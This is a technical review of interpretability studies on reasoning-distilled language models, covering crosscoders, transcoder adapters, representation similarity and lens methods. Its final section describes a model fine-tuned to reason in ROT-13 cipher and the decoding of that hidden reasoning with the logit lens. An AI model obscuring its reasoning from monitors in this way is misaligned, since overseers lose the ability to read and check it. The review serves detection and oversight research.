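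Effective rank can't replace this count. Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane have an effective rank of 2, and so do two directions at right angles, although the first arrangement stores three features and the second two. Applying the count to a real output layer would require knowing its true features, which a sparse dictionary only estimates.

Sparse Readout Prism reports the share of each dictionary's features that are active on fewer than one row in a thousand. At k = 256, the share is 38% for the Qwen student and 39% for the Llama student, compared with 29% for Qwen3.5-9B and 53% for Ministral. So the students' dictionaries don't look unusual in how they spread features over tokens. But this is a weak clue. He and colleagues chose the size of each dictionary in advance, so the shares don't reveal how many features the output layers contain.

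### What distillation would be expected to do to the rows

None of these studies compares a reasoning-trained model with its base model. Liu and colleagues tested no reasoning models, Kulkarni and colleagues trained only small models of their own, and Shravan's six models include no such pair. The expectations below are inferences from the gradient and from the size of the weight changes in the previous section.

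Distillation probably shifted all the rows together somewhat. Assuming DeepSeek used Adam, as is standard, each update would have pushed the rows for tokens absent from the traces away from the traces' hidden states. This could noticeably change the mean pairwise cosine, but subtracting the mean row from every row would remove this shared shift.

A shift shared by only part of the vocabulary would survive centring. If half of the rows moved by a vector s and the other half stayed in place, centring would leave a change of s/2 in the rows that moved and −s/2 in the rest. A dictionary could still represent this easily, since each row would need at most one extra direction out of its 256.

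Changes specific to individual tokens would be harder for the dictionary to reconstruct. Suppose distillation changed every centred row by 15% of its length, each in its own random direction. The 15% is illustrative, because no reliable figure has been published for either student. If the dictionary captured none of this change, row explained variance would fall by about two percentage points. The mean squared overlap would hardly move, because random changes bring it closer to 1/d, where it may already be. The four measures are therefore unlikely to detect the kind of change that matters most for decomposition.

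Such changes could still affect predictions strongly, because they wouldn't point in random directions. Before Adam rescales it, each update to a row is a multiple of a hidden state, so the total change lies along hidden states from the training text. Any part of the change that the dictionary misses could therefore cause much larger logit errors than a random residual of the same length. So distillation could lower top-token agreement while barely changing row explained variance, which is the pattern that separates the Llama student from Ministral. But pretraining also builds rows out of hidden states, so the pattern could have existed before distillation.

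Distillation may also have changed the lengths of the output rows, which He and colleagues suspect vary unusually widely in the students. In OLMo-1B, row length increases with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then decreases. Reasoning traces have very different word frequencies from ordinary text, so training on them could lengthen some rows and shorten others. Cosine-based measures would miss this because they ignore length, but comparing each row's length before and after distillation would show it.

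RLVR should affect these measures much less because its updates are far smaller, unless it changes the output layer much more than the rest of the model.

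## How reasoning training changes the hidden states that feed the output layer

A rebuilt output layer can lose top tokens because the hidden states changed, even if none of the output layer's rows did. The evidence on hidden states is more direct than the evidence on rows. Several teams compared a reasoning model with its own base model, including one that examined the Qwen student and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But much of this work concerns the middle of the network, while the output layer uses only the last layer's hidden state.

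### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder uses one list of features for both models, which avoids having to match features between separate dictionaries. At each position in a text, it takes the hidden states of the base model and the student and computes a single strength for every feature:

f = ReLU(E_base h_base + E_student h_student + b)

Here E_base and E_student are encoder matrices and b is a constant vector. The crosscoder rebuilds both states from the same feature strengths but uses separate directions for each model, so feature k contributes f_k d_k,base to the base's state and f_k d_k,student to the student's. Training minimizes the squared error of both rebuilt states plus an L1 penalty, which sums each feature's strength times the combined length of its two directions.

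These lengths indicate which model a feature belongs to. Baek and Tegmark summarize them in a score named the normalized relative norm (NRN):

NRN = |d_student| / (|d_base| + |d_student|)

A score near 1 means the feature is specific to the student, and a score near 0 means it is specific to the base. A feature whose two directions are equally long scores 0.5 and counts as shared. If the student's direction has length 3 and the base's has length 1, the score is 0.75.

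### Features that appear and disappear in training

Baek and Tegmark's crosscoders for the 1.5B, 7B and 14B Qwen students each had 32,768 features and covered only the middle layer. Half of the 400 million training tokens came from R1's reasoning traces and half from general text. Most features scored close to 0.5, and feature counts fell off roughly exponentially toward both ends of the scale, so the students mostly kept their bases' features. The features most specific to the students included some for checking a calculation, as well as the self-correction features mentioned earlier.

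Adding a single feature's direction to the student's hidden state could change how long the student reasoned. With one feature, it rechecked its answer to "What is 5-1?" at extreme length. With another, probably related to words such as "therefore", it solved a simple number sequence in a few lines instead of second-guessing its answer.

Baek and Tegmark also removed features and measured the logits of words that signal a type of reasoning, such as "wait" for self-correction. These logits fell sharply in the student but hardly changed in the base model. The test somewhat favors this result because they removed only features with an NRN above 0.5, whose directions are by definition longer in the student. Removing them therefore takes more out of the student's hidden state.

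These student models can't show whether reinforcement learning would have changed the hidden states in the same way. In a controlled comparison, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026, *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*) trained two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They used reasoning distillation for one version, training it on correct reasoning traces written by Qwen3-32B, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) with GRPO for the other. They then trained crosscoders on the middle layers.

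Fine-tuning produced many features with an NRN above 0.8, some of them close to 1. It also left a considerable number near 0, which suggests that the fine-tuned model had largely lost some of the base model's features. RLVR produced few features at either end. A crosscoder trained on all three models at once showed the same contrast, as did a repetition with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both methods used the same data, but the comparison did not control for the size of the updates, because the learning rate for fine-tuning was 50 times that for RLVR.

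Shi and colleagues also report that the new features from fine-tuning stabilize early, while those from RLVR keep changing. They took the 50 most model-specific features at each of five checkpoints and counted how many reappeared at the others. This result is less secure because each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, and they warn that features with the same index in separately trained crosscoders need not correspond. If RLVR barely changes the features, its top 50 may also differ from the rest by little more than noise.

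They also looked for features behind RLVR's gains outside mathematics. They selected questions that the base model got wrong and the RLVR model got right, and kept the features that were more active in the RLVR model on all five test sets, 50 in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model. Setting these features to zero made the RLVR models miss 14% to 46% of the questions, and raising them in the base models fixed 13% to 56%. The second result is weaker than it looks, because the base models had failed every one of these questions. Random guessing among four or five options would therefore fix 20% to 25% of them, and four of the ten gains are no larger than that.

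### When a shared feature looks new

Both crosscoder studies used the L1 penalty, which can make shared features look specific to one model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways this happens.

In the first, complete shrinkage, the penalty cuts a weak direction to zero. Suppose a feature with strength 1 accounts for a component of length 0.6 in the student's state and 0.3 in the base's, so its true NRN is 0.67. With a penalty weight of 0.6, the crosscoder chooses the base direction's length d to minimize

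(0.3 − d)² + 0.6 d

The minimum is at d = 0. The same calculation for the student gives a length of 0.3, so the feature has an NRN of 1 and appears to be absent from the base model.

The second artefact is latent decoupling. The crosscoder can represent one shared concept with two features, one that reconstructs only the student's state and another that reconstructs only the base's, with the same L1 penalty as a single shared feature. A shared feature that should score 0.5 then becomes two features that score 1 and 0. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern after fine-tuning, with apparently new features at one end and apparently lost ones at the other, so some of that turnover could be shared features counted twice.

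Minder and colleagues tested for both artefacts in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. For each feature that seemed to exist only in the chat model, they found the multiple of its direction that best fitted the base model's hidden states, and divided it by the best multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model. Most of these features failed the test when the crosscoder used the L1 penalty, but most passed when it instead kept a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch. Models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge showed similar effects.

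The numbers of model-specific features in both studies are therefore probably too high. The contrast between fine-tuning and RLVR is more reliable because the same penalty applied to both, but the penalty can still exaggerate it. A feature that weakens moderately during fine-tuning may drop to zero, while one that weakens slightly during RLVR remains, so a difference in the amount of weakening can look like the loss of a feature.

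The NRN also rises if one model has longer hidden states, as Minder and colleagues saw in Gemma's chat model. Baek and Tegmark compared three pairs of models and found the highest average NRN in the 14B pair. They take this as a sign that larger students develop more features of their own, but longer hidden states could also explain it. The normalization before the output layer would remove a uniform increase in length.

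Even the better crosscoder missed much of what chat training changed. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's hidden state that it failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the chat behavior as the part it reconstructed.

### What changed in the Qwen student

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the Qwen student with a different method. Instead of hidden states, they decomposed the change in the feed-forward blocks, which help write those states. In each of the student's 28 layers, they replaced the feed-forward block with the base's and trained a sparse adapter beside it to supply the difference:

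base block(x) + adapter(x) ≈ student block(x)

Each adapter has 8,192 features and a constant vector. The adapters were trained on 50,000 reasoning traces by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Qwen. They were trained to match the student's predictions and hidden states, with a penalty on active features.

This method replaces only the feed-forward blocks, so every version keeps the student's output layer. Hu and colleagues don't analyze that layer, but one of their controls gives some evidence about it. This control combines the base model's feed-forward blocks with the student's attention, embeddings and output layer, and has no adapters. They tested each version on text the student wrote.

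| Model | Positions where its top token differs from the student's |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.2% |
| Hybrid without adapters | 28.5% |
| Hybrid with the sparsest adapters | 13.6% |
| Hybrid with the densest adapters | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with its feed-forward blocks fine-tuned instead | 8.5% |

Giving the base model the student's weights everywhere outside the feed-forward blocks, including the output layer, removes only about a quarter of its disagreement with the student. The adapters remove most of the rest. The hybrid also barely reasons, with answers averaging about 1,200 tokens, and refitting its normalization gains did not help.

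The hybrid almost never writes "wait", although it scores tokens with the student's output layer, so that layer's row for "wait" doesn't produce the habit on its own. Hu and colleagues gave the hybrid two groups of adapter features, 2.4% of the total. One group has 4,812 features that push up the logit of "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively". The other has 811 features that are active mainly at fixed places in the prompt's formatting. With both groups, the hybrid wrote "wait" 8.2 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 5.5 for the full set of adapters. With only the first group the rate was 1.5, and with only the second it was 0.2.

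This is the best available evidence that "wait" has a higher logit in distilled models because the hidden states changed. It doesn't rule out that the row for "wait" changed too. Testing that would require swapping the output layers, which Hu and colleagues did not do.

Removing the two groups from the full adapters cut the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and more than halved the length of the answers. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, the AIME 2025 exam. In one case, the model had found the correct answer to a problem, 70, but its most likely next token was still "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced the causes of that prediction and found no meaningful contribution from the number 70 or from any adapter feature that checks answers. The main contributions came from the features that promote hesitation words, which depended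 on the formatting features and on representations already present in the base model.

Most of what the adapters learned has no obvious connection to hesitation. GPT-5-mini classified a sample of 7,000 features by the text that activated them and the tokens they promoted. It put 48% under general language, 37% under mathematics, science or code, and 8.6% under behaviors typical of reasoning models. All the text came from reasoning traces, 92% of them on mathematics or code, which may have raised the share of technical features. The same method classified only 3% of ordinary feed-forward neurons as reasoning-related in both the base model and the student.

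Because distillation also changed how the model handles punctuation, common words and technical notation, the hidden states could have shifted relative to a large part of the vocabulary. If it had mainly added a few reasoning habits, one could look for its effects in the logits of a few dozen words. A shift that broad would help explain why the rebuilt layer loses top tokens even on ordinary web text.

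Reasoning itself may not need such broad changes. Ward, Riechers and Shai recovered 73% to 90% of the reasoning performance of full fine-tuning in Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct by training a rank-1 adapter, which changes a weight matrix along a single direction. Much of the change in a distilled model may therefore be a by-product of long training on another model's text.

### Overall shape and local neighborhoods

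One can also compare hidden states without a dictionary. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, did so at every layer with two main measures. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall arrangement of the states. Let X and Y hold the two models' hidden states for the same text, with one row per token and the mean subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

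where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating all the states or scaling them equally leaves CKA at 1. Uneven stretching lowers it. For example, take four states at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Stretching the first coordinate threefold lowers CKA to 0.78.

CKA mostly reflects the directions along which the states vary most, so many weak features could rearrange without changing it much. Nearest-neighbor overlap is more sensitive to such changes. For each token's state, it takes the k most similar states in each model by cosine similarity, then divides the number in both lists by the number in either. If three of five neighbors are the same, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

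The main comparison follows three models, each trained from the one before: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the 1.5B Qwen student, and a model Nvidia trained with unusually long RLVR. CKA dropped under distillation but stayed high under RLVR. The table gives the overlap, averaged over layers, and a third measure, axis alignment.

| Measure | Distillation | Prolonged RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor overlap, k = 5 | 0.052 | 0.455 |
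| Neighbor overlap, k = 10 | 0.068 | 0.484 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 50 | 0.132 | 0.577 |
| Axis alignment, reasoning traces | 0.108 | 0.161 |
| Axis alignment, general exam questions | 0.223 | 0.834 |

A typical hidden state kept roughly one of its ten nearest neighbors after distillation and six or seven after RLVR. So RLVR largely preserved the overall shape of the hidden states but rearranged neighborhoods within it, while distillation changed both much more. Measuring the overlaps on reasoning traces may exaggerate the difference, because this kind of text was unfamiliar to the base model but not to the student or the RLVR model.

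To compute axis alignment, Chan and colleagues find the rotation that best maps one model's states onto the other's. The score is 1 if each coordinate maps onto a single coordinate, and low if the rotation mixes many of them. The prolonged run scored only 0.161, close to distillation, while six other RLVR pairs scored 0.44 to 0.99 on reasoning traces. However, one passage of the paper describes the prolonged run's rotation as almost a one-to-one match.

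Chan and colleagues probably go too far in interpreting the low score for distillation as destructive mixing of features. A random rotation in 1,536 dimensions, the width of these models, would score about 0.10, so a score of 0.108 taken literally would mean that hardly any coordinate had kept its role. That is implausible, at least for the 7B pair, because Hu and colleagues built a hybrid from the student's attention and the base's feed-forward blocks, and it predicts the student's tokens better than the base does. This would be very unlikely if the two models used unrelated coordinates, although about a third of the hybrid's benchmark answers degenerated into repetition. The low score may instead come from directions with little variance, where noise largely determines the best rotation. If so, applying a base's output layer to its student's states should still give meaningful results.

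Axis alignment was higher on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many fields, than on reasoning traces for all eight pairs. He et al. measured top-token agreement on web text, which resembles neither exam questions nor reasoning traces. If hidden states change most on reasoning traces, results from those traces overstate the change that could have affected their measurement.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics problems in three ways: with RLVR, by fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's answers with its long thinking included, and by fine-tuning on its answers without that thinking. They projected the hidden states at each layer onto their two main directions and measured how far the center moved, averaged over layers.

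| Training | Shift on mathematics | Shift on other reasoning | Shift on non-reasoning tasks | Average score on non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | – | – | – | 45.7 |
| RLVR | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2 |
| Fine-tuning, with thinking | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| Fine-tuning, without thinking | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0 |

RLVR moved the center least on every kind of task, and its next-token probabilities also stayed closer to the base model's. But on non-reasoning tasks, fine-tuning with thinking moved the center almost as little as RLVR did, yet the scores were far apart. Fine-tuning without thinking moved it by far the most but lowered the score less than fine-tuning with thinking. Huan and colleagues attribute the loss of general ability to drift in the hidden states, but these figures suggest that the center's position in two dimensions misses most of what affects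 the scores.

### Are the students' states harder to decode?

*Cat, Rat, Meow* suggests that R1-distilled models have less need for easily decoded hidden states, and other figures in the paper are relevant to that suggestion. They come from a test of which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. For each of 2,539 triplets, the experimenters used cosine similarity to find which of the two words had a hidden state closer to the third word's. They then counted how often that was the word most people chose. Each figure below is for the model's best layer.

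| Model | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, pretrained | 67% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 78% | 79% |
| R1-distilled Qwen student | 64% | 71% |

The 7B student scores below the instruction-tuned model but above the pretrained one, so it is not clear that distillation made its states harder to decode. Instruction tuning may have improved the states in a way that distillation did not. The test also omits the base models from which the students were trained, so the effects of distillation cannot be separated from those of mathematics training.

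The measurements of feature geometry by Baek and Tegmark don't settle the matter either. They tested whether pairs of words with the same relation form parallelograms, as in man : woman and king : queen. For hidden states a, b, c and d, they computed

loss = ‖a − b − c + d‖ / √(‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + ‖c‖² + ‖d‖²)

after reducing the middle-layer states to 20 dimensions. The loss is zero if the two differences match exactly. The 14B student did better than its base on every relation tested, while the 1.5B student generally did worse than its base. Size may not be the reason, because DeepSeek trained the 14B student from a general model and the 1.5B student from a Math model. In any case, neat parallelograms in 20 dimensions say little about how many features share the full space.

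Chan and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to sort news articles by topic from one model's hidden states, then applied it unchanged to the other model's. It transferred better across RLVR than across distillation. They describe this as preservation of the "linear readout", but that term refers to the fitted classifier, and the test did not use the output layer.

### Are the states more crowded?

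None of these studies counted features per dimension, so they don't show whether reasoning training makes superposition denser. The number of features in a crosscoder can't measure density because the researcher sets it in advance. Baek and Tegmark used 32,768 for all three model sizes. Fine-tuning also seems to both add and remove features, and if the gains and losses roughly balanced, density would stay about the same even if many features changed. CKA and neighbor overlap can't measure density either, since replacing a thousand features with a thousand others would lower both without changing the density.

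The adapters roughly indicate how many extra features are active at once, which determines how much those features interfere with one another. Hu and colleagues did most of their analysis with adapters that average 1.4 active features per layer, or about 39 per token across the network. They cite 20 to 200 active features as typical for a dictionary that reconstructs a single full block. By this measure, distillation added a fairly sparse set of features to the base model's computation. But the sparsity penalty partly determines this count, and the adapters don't show which of the base model's features became less active.

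The sparsest adapters average only 0.1 active features per layer, so at least 90% of the time an adapter adds only its constant vector. These adapters still halve the hybrid's disagreement with the student. Some of that reduction could come from a few features active in the prompt that influence later tokens through attention. The rest may come from the constant vectors, which would mean that part of distillation's effect is a fixed shift of the hidden states.

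Such a shift would matter for the output layer even if superposition stayed the same. Adding a vector s to every hidden state changes the margin between tokens A and B by s · (w_A − w_B), whereas adding a vector to every row leaves the margin unchanged. In the toy example from the first section, adding (0.6, 0) to the normalized state changes the lead of "bug" over "ticket" from 0.5 to −0.1. The shift also changes a rebuilt layer's error in the margin by s · (r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the residuals of the two rows. If s points along directions that the dictionary captures poorly, the rebuilt layer will make the same extra error at every position, and top-token agreement will fall even if the rows don't change.

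No one has yet measured how much of the change in the students' hidden states lies along those residuals. The crosscoder studies stopped at the middle layer, and Hu and colleagues covered every layer but did not decompose the output layer. The comparison of students with their bases outlined earlier would measure this.

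## How well lenses read the middle layers of reasoning models

A lens applies the output layer to hidden states from the middle of a model, so its readings also depend on how reasoning training affects those states. It uses the output layer's original rows, not the rebuilt ones, so the students' low top-token agreement doesn't make a lens less accurate on them. The low agreement only limits how fully a sparse dictionary can explain the lens's scores. The lens's own accuracy depends on its type and on what counts as accuracy.

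### How the fitted lenses work

The logit lens treats a direction as if it meant the same thing in every layer. This is a fair approximation near the end of a model, because each layer adds to the state it receives instead of replacing it, but it gets worse in earlier layers. Fitted lenses correct for this with a map from layer ℓ to the last layer.

The tuned lens, which He and colleagues credit to a 2023 paper by Belrose and colleagues, has a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ for each layer:

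tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

W_U is the output layer and norm is the model's final normalization. Fitting the map means running the model on a corpus and adjusting A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's last-layer probabilities.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They calculate its map from the model's own gradients instead of training it to predict anything. For one prompt, the Jacobian matrix records how much each coordinate of the final state would change if one nudged each coordinate of the middle state. The lens uses the average of these matrices:

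J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The calculation runs the model on a prompt and stores every hidden state. A backward pass for each coordinate of the final state then computes that coordinate's gradient with respect to all the stored states. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 excerpts of 128 tokens. Because t′ includes later positions, the lens also responds to words that a state makes more likely further on. Averaging over prompts filters out effects that occur in only one context. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens.

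In the toy example from the first section, suppose a middle state is (1.4, 0.2) and the later layers swap its two coordinates. The Jacobian lens makes the same swap and scores (0.2, 1.4), which gives logits of 3.0 for "bug", 2.5 for "ticket" and −0.8 for "door". The logit lens scores (1.4, 0.2) without the swap and gives 1.8, 3.1 and 4.0, so it ranks the three words in the opposite order.

### Three meanings of fidelity

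A lens can be faithful because it matches the model's final prediction, because it reveals an intermediate result the model must have computed, or because the model actually uses its directions. Gurnee and colleagues measured all three on Anthropic's Claude models, and the lens that best matched the final prediction was the worst at revealing intermediate results.

In one of their prompts, the model has to work out "Mars" to reach the answer "red". The Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increases. The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58, on a scale from 0 to 100 by depth, it produces fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onward. That is a success if the goal is to match the final prediction, but it hides the intermediate step because "Mars" ranks lower, if it appears at all.

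This happens because the tuned lens is trained to predict the final token, and recovering an intermediate result does not lower its loss. In the first third of the model, the matrix A_ℓ is close to the identity, and almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from the constant b_ℓ, which is the same for every text.

Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts. Solving each prompt requires a known one-token concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted answer. To measure recovery, they counted how often this concept was among a lens's top tokens in any layer. To measure causal relevance, they removed the concept's lens direction from the hidden state and recorded how much the model's predictions changed.

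| Lens | Match with final prediction | Recovery of intermediates | Effect of removing its directions (two-step questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Second in most layers | Second | About half that of the Jacobian lens |
| Tuned lens | Best in every layer | Worst | About half that of the Jacobian lens |
| Jacobian lens | Worst in most layers | Best | Largest |

The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on two of the six sets because it is biased toward the next token, which at the tested position in those sets was a period or a line break.

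A stricter causal test swaps one concept for another. If V holds the lens directions of two tokens as columns, the coordinates of a state h along them are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The edited state is

h′ = h + V(swapped c − c)

The swap leaves everything outside the two directions unchanged. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6 on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

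Even a correct reading may be irrelevant to what the model is doing. When Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens about equally often whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed Claude's answer when Claude was asked to name the passage's language, and changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when Claude was asked to name a famous author in that language. But when Claude was asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

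These measures need careful interpretation when one of the models is a trained reasoner. Agreement with the final prediction depends partly on how predictable the text is, so a lens may score higher on a reasoning trace just because the trace is repetitive. Recovery depends on whether the model leaves its intermediate results unwritten. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position, apart from those of likely next tokens, hurt performance on GSM8K much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They attribute the difference to the written steps replacing computation that would otherwise have to happen in the hidden states.

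A distilled model has learned to write out nearly every step of its reasoning, so its middle layers may hold fewer intermediate results that it hasn't written out. A lens would then recover fewer of these results even if it were just as accurate. A fair comparison would make the distilled model and its base model answer immediately, and would use only questions that both get right.

### How reasoning training could make a lens less accurate

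Changed hidden states are the most likely cause, given how much distillation rearranged them in the models Chan and colleagues compared. If training adds a fixed vector s to every state in a middle layer, a logit lens will give higher scores at every position to tokens whose unembedding rows point along s. Those tokens are an artifact if the later layers cancel s, but otherwise they reflect a real change in what the model is likely to write.

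Every lens ends with the output layer, so changed rows affect every lens. Refitting helps a tuned lens more than a Jacobian lens, because the tuned lens learns its map through the output layer and can offset a change that many rows share. The Jacobian lens computes J_ℓ without the output layer, so refitting it doesn't correct for changed rows. But the model's final scores use the same rows, so a changed row lowers fidelity only if it affects middle states differently from final ones.

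A fitted map can also go out of date when the model is trained further. Suppose that training stops the later layers in the toy model from swapping coordinates, and that the middle state for the same prompt is now (0.2, 1.4). The model still predicts "bug", but the old map still swaps the coordinates and gives "door". A map fitted to the new model would fix this. The logit lens has no fitted map, so it provides a useful check. If refitting restores the fitted lens's accuracy, the old map caused the errors. If the logit lens and the refitted lens have both become worse, the hidden states or the rows are more likely causes.

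Distillation moved the weights much further than RLVR did, and the topic classifier from Chan and colleagues transferred less well across distillation than across RLVR. A base model's lens should therefore work better on an RLVR model than on a distilled one.

The length of the fitting texts could matter too. A Jacobian lens fitted on 128-token excerpts measures effects at most 127 positions ahead, while DeepSeek's reasoning traces run to several thousand tokens. If a model's state at the start of a solution affects a step thousands of tokens later, the standard fitting method could miss that effect.

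### Lens readings before and after further training

Gurnee and colleagues compared a production Claude model with its pretrained base. In one test, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. As the models process that sentence, the top words in the Jacobian lens include "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the post-trained model, and "pain", "now" and "feels" for the base. Both models then give similar replies.

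This comparison shows what the lens displays in each model, not how accurate the lens is. The base model could hold the same warning in a form the lens reads poorly, but another test makes that less likely. When users mentioned a recent death, words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked highest in the lens output for both models once the reply had begun, so the lens can read these words in the base model. The models differed mainly while they were still processing the user's message. Because post-training covers far more than reasoning, none of these results isolate the effect of reasoning training.

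A second experiment gives better evidence that lens directions can remain causally relevant after fine-tuning. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through each of about ten thousand tasks, asked it to reflect, and fine-tuned it on reflections that drew on ethical principles. When they then tested it without asking for reflection, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the Jacobian lens, and the model's average dishonesty score on one benchmark had fallen from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 related lens directions raised the score to 0.22. Removing them from the original model left its score at 0.25, so only the fine-tuned model was using those directions.

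The experiment also suggests that reasoning training should change lens readings even where fidelity stays the same. Training a model to write certain words in a context can make those words appear in its middle layers before it writes them, or even if it never writes them. A student that has learned to write "wait" might show "wait" in its middle layers more often than its base model does, and the lens readings could be correct for both models.

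One could test whether a base model's lens still works after reasoning training by fitting one lens on the base and another on the student, then applying both to the hidden states of both models. The obvious score for a tuned lens is KL divergence from the final prediction, which the lens is trained to minimize. The test also needs questions with known intermediate steps and some swaps, because a transferred lens could have low KL divergence and still miss every intermediate result. The fitting takes a manageable amount of compute. He et al. fitted a Jacobian lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 texts in about 11 hours on one A40, and Gurnee et al. found that a Jacobian lens fitted on only ten prompts beat the other two lenses.

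### The text used to fit a lens changes what it shows

Such a comparison must also fit both models' lenses on the same text. He and colleagues fitted Jacobian lenses on 100 English or 100 Chinese web texts and applied them to the same hidden states from 80 prompts. For Ministral-3-8B, they drew two separate sets of texts in each language to see how much the choice of texts matters within a language. The table gives results for the first of the two English–Chinese pairs, and results for the second are nearly the same.

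| Ministral-3-8B | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese lenses: different top token | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Two English lenses: different top token | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Two Chinese lenses: different top token | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| English and Chinese lenses: same dominant feature | 44% | 78% | 76% | 66% |

The English and Chinese lenses for Qwen3.5-9B often give different words for the same concept. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens gives "London" and the Chinese lens gives 伦敦, the Chinese word for London. Both outputs have the same dominant feature, which is the sparse-dictionary feature that contributes most to a lens's top token.

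The effect also appears between languages that share a script. On Qwen3.5-9B, English and German lenses gave different top tokens for 29% to 80% of prompts, depending on the layer, and tripling the number of texts used to fit them made little difference. The type of lens matters about as much as the language. A Jacobian lens and a simpler variant of the tuned lens, both fitted on the same English texts, gave different top tokens for 49% to 92% of prompts.

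The language of a reading can come from the text used to fit the lens. On 39 of 80 prompts for Qwen3.5-9B, the most common script in the readings was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. This complicates a finding by Gurnee and colleagues, who asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small", saw the English word "big" in the middle layers, and took it as a sign that the model partly "thinks in English". They also showed that swapping "big" for "long" changed the Chinese answer to match, which is good evidence that the model uses the direction labeled "big", whatever the language of the label.

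Both models' lenses should be fitted on the same texts. If each lens were fitted on text its own model wrote, the student's text would be full of reasoning traces and its base's would not, so the lenses could differ even if the models' later layers worked identically. Fitting two lenses per model on separate samples would show how much disagreement to expect by chance. In Ministral, this disagreement was 1% to 10%.

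Comparing features instead of top tokens reduces the dependence on the corpus but doesn't remove it. The contributions of all features had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99 between lenses fitted on text in the same language, and about 0.70 between English and Chinese lenses. Comparing features would also be somewhat less precise in the students, because their dictionaries leave larger errors in the scores.

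The corpus effect appears in both Ministral, a base model, and Qwen3.5-9B, which is very probably a trained reasoner. The English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51% to 80% of prompts in Qwen, compared with 64% to 100% in Ministral. The tested layers and the rules for counting a disagreement differed between models, so these ranges can't show whether reasoning training makes lenses more or less sensitive to their corpus.

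### Reading a distilled model that reasons in cipher

The most direct evidence on an R1-distilled model comes from Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a larger relative of the Llama student, to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "wait" becomes "jnvg". The training data were 85,500 of the model's own responses with the reasoning converted to ROT-13. They fine-tuned low-rank adapters on the attention and feed-forward matrices and left the output layer as DeepSeek had trained it.

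Fang and Marks tested the model on 50 questions that each take two steps, such as naming the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. The model usually named the right person (73.5%) and state (83.7%) in its encoded reasoning. They applied the plain logit lens as the model wrote and measured the probability the lens gave to the English version of each word. That probability peaked around layer 58 of 80.

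A measure based on the final prediction would count these readings as errors, because the model's next token was cipher text. A tuned lens fitted to this model would also learn to output cipher text, which might make it less useful.

Fang and Marks then reconstructed whole passages without using the cipher's key. They took the lens's top token at each position, dropped repeats and had a small language model turn the result into readable English. A larger model graded how well the reconstruction matched the true reasoning. Readings from layer 58 scored far better than those from layer 40, and keeping only high-confidence tokens improved the score further.

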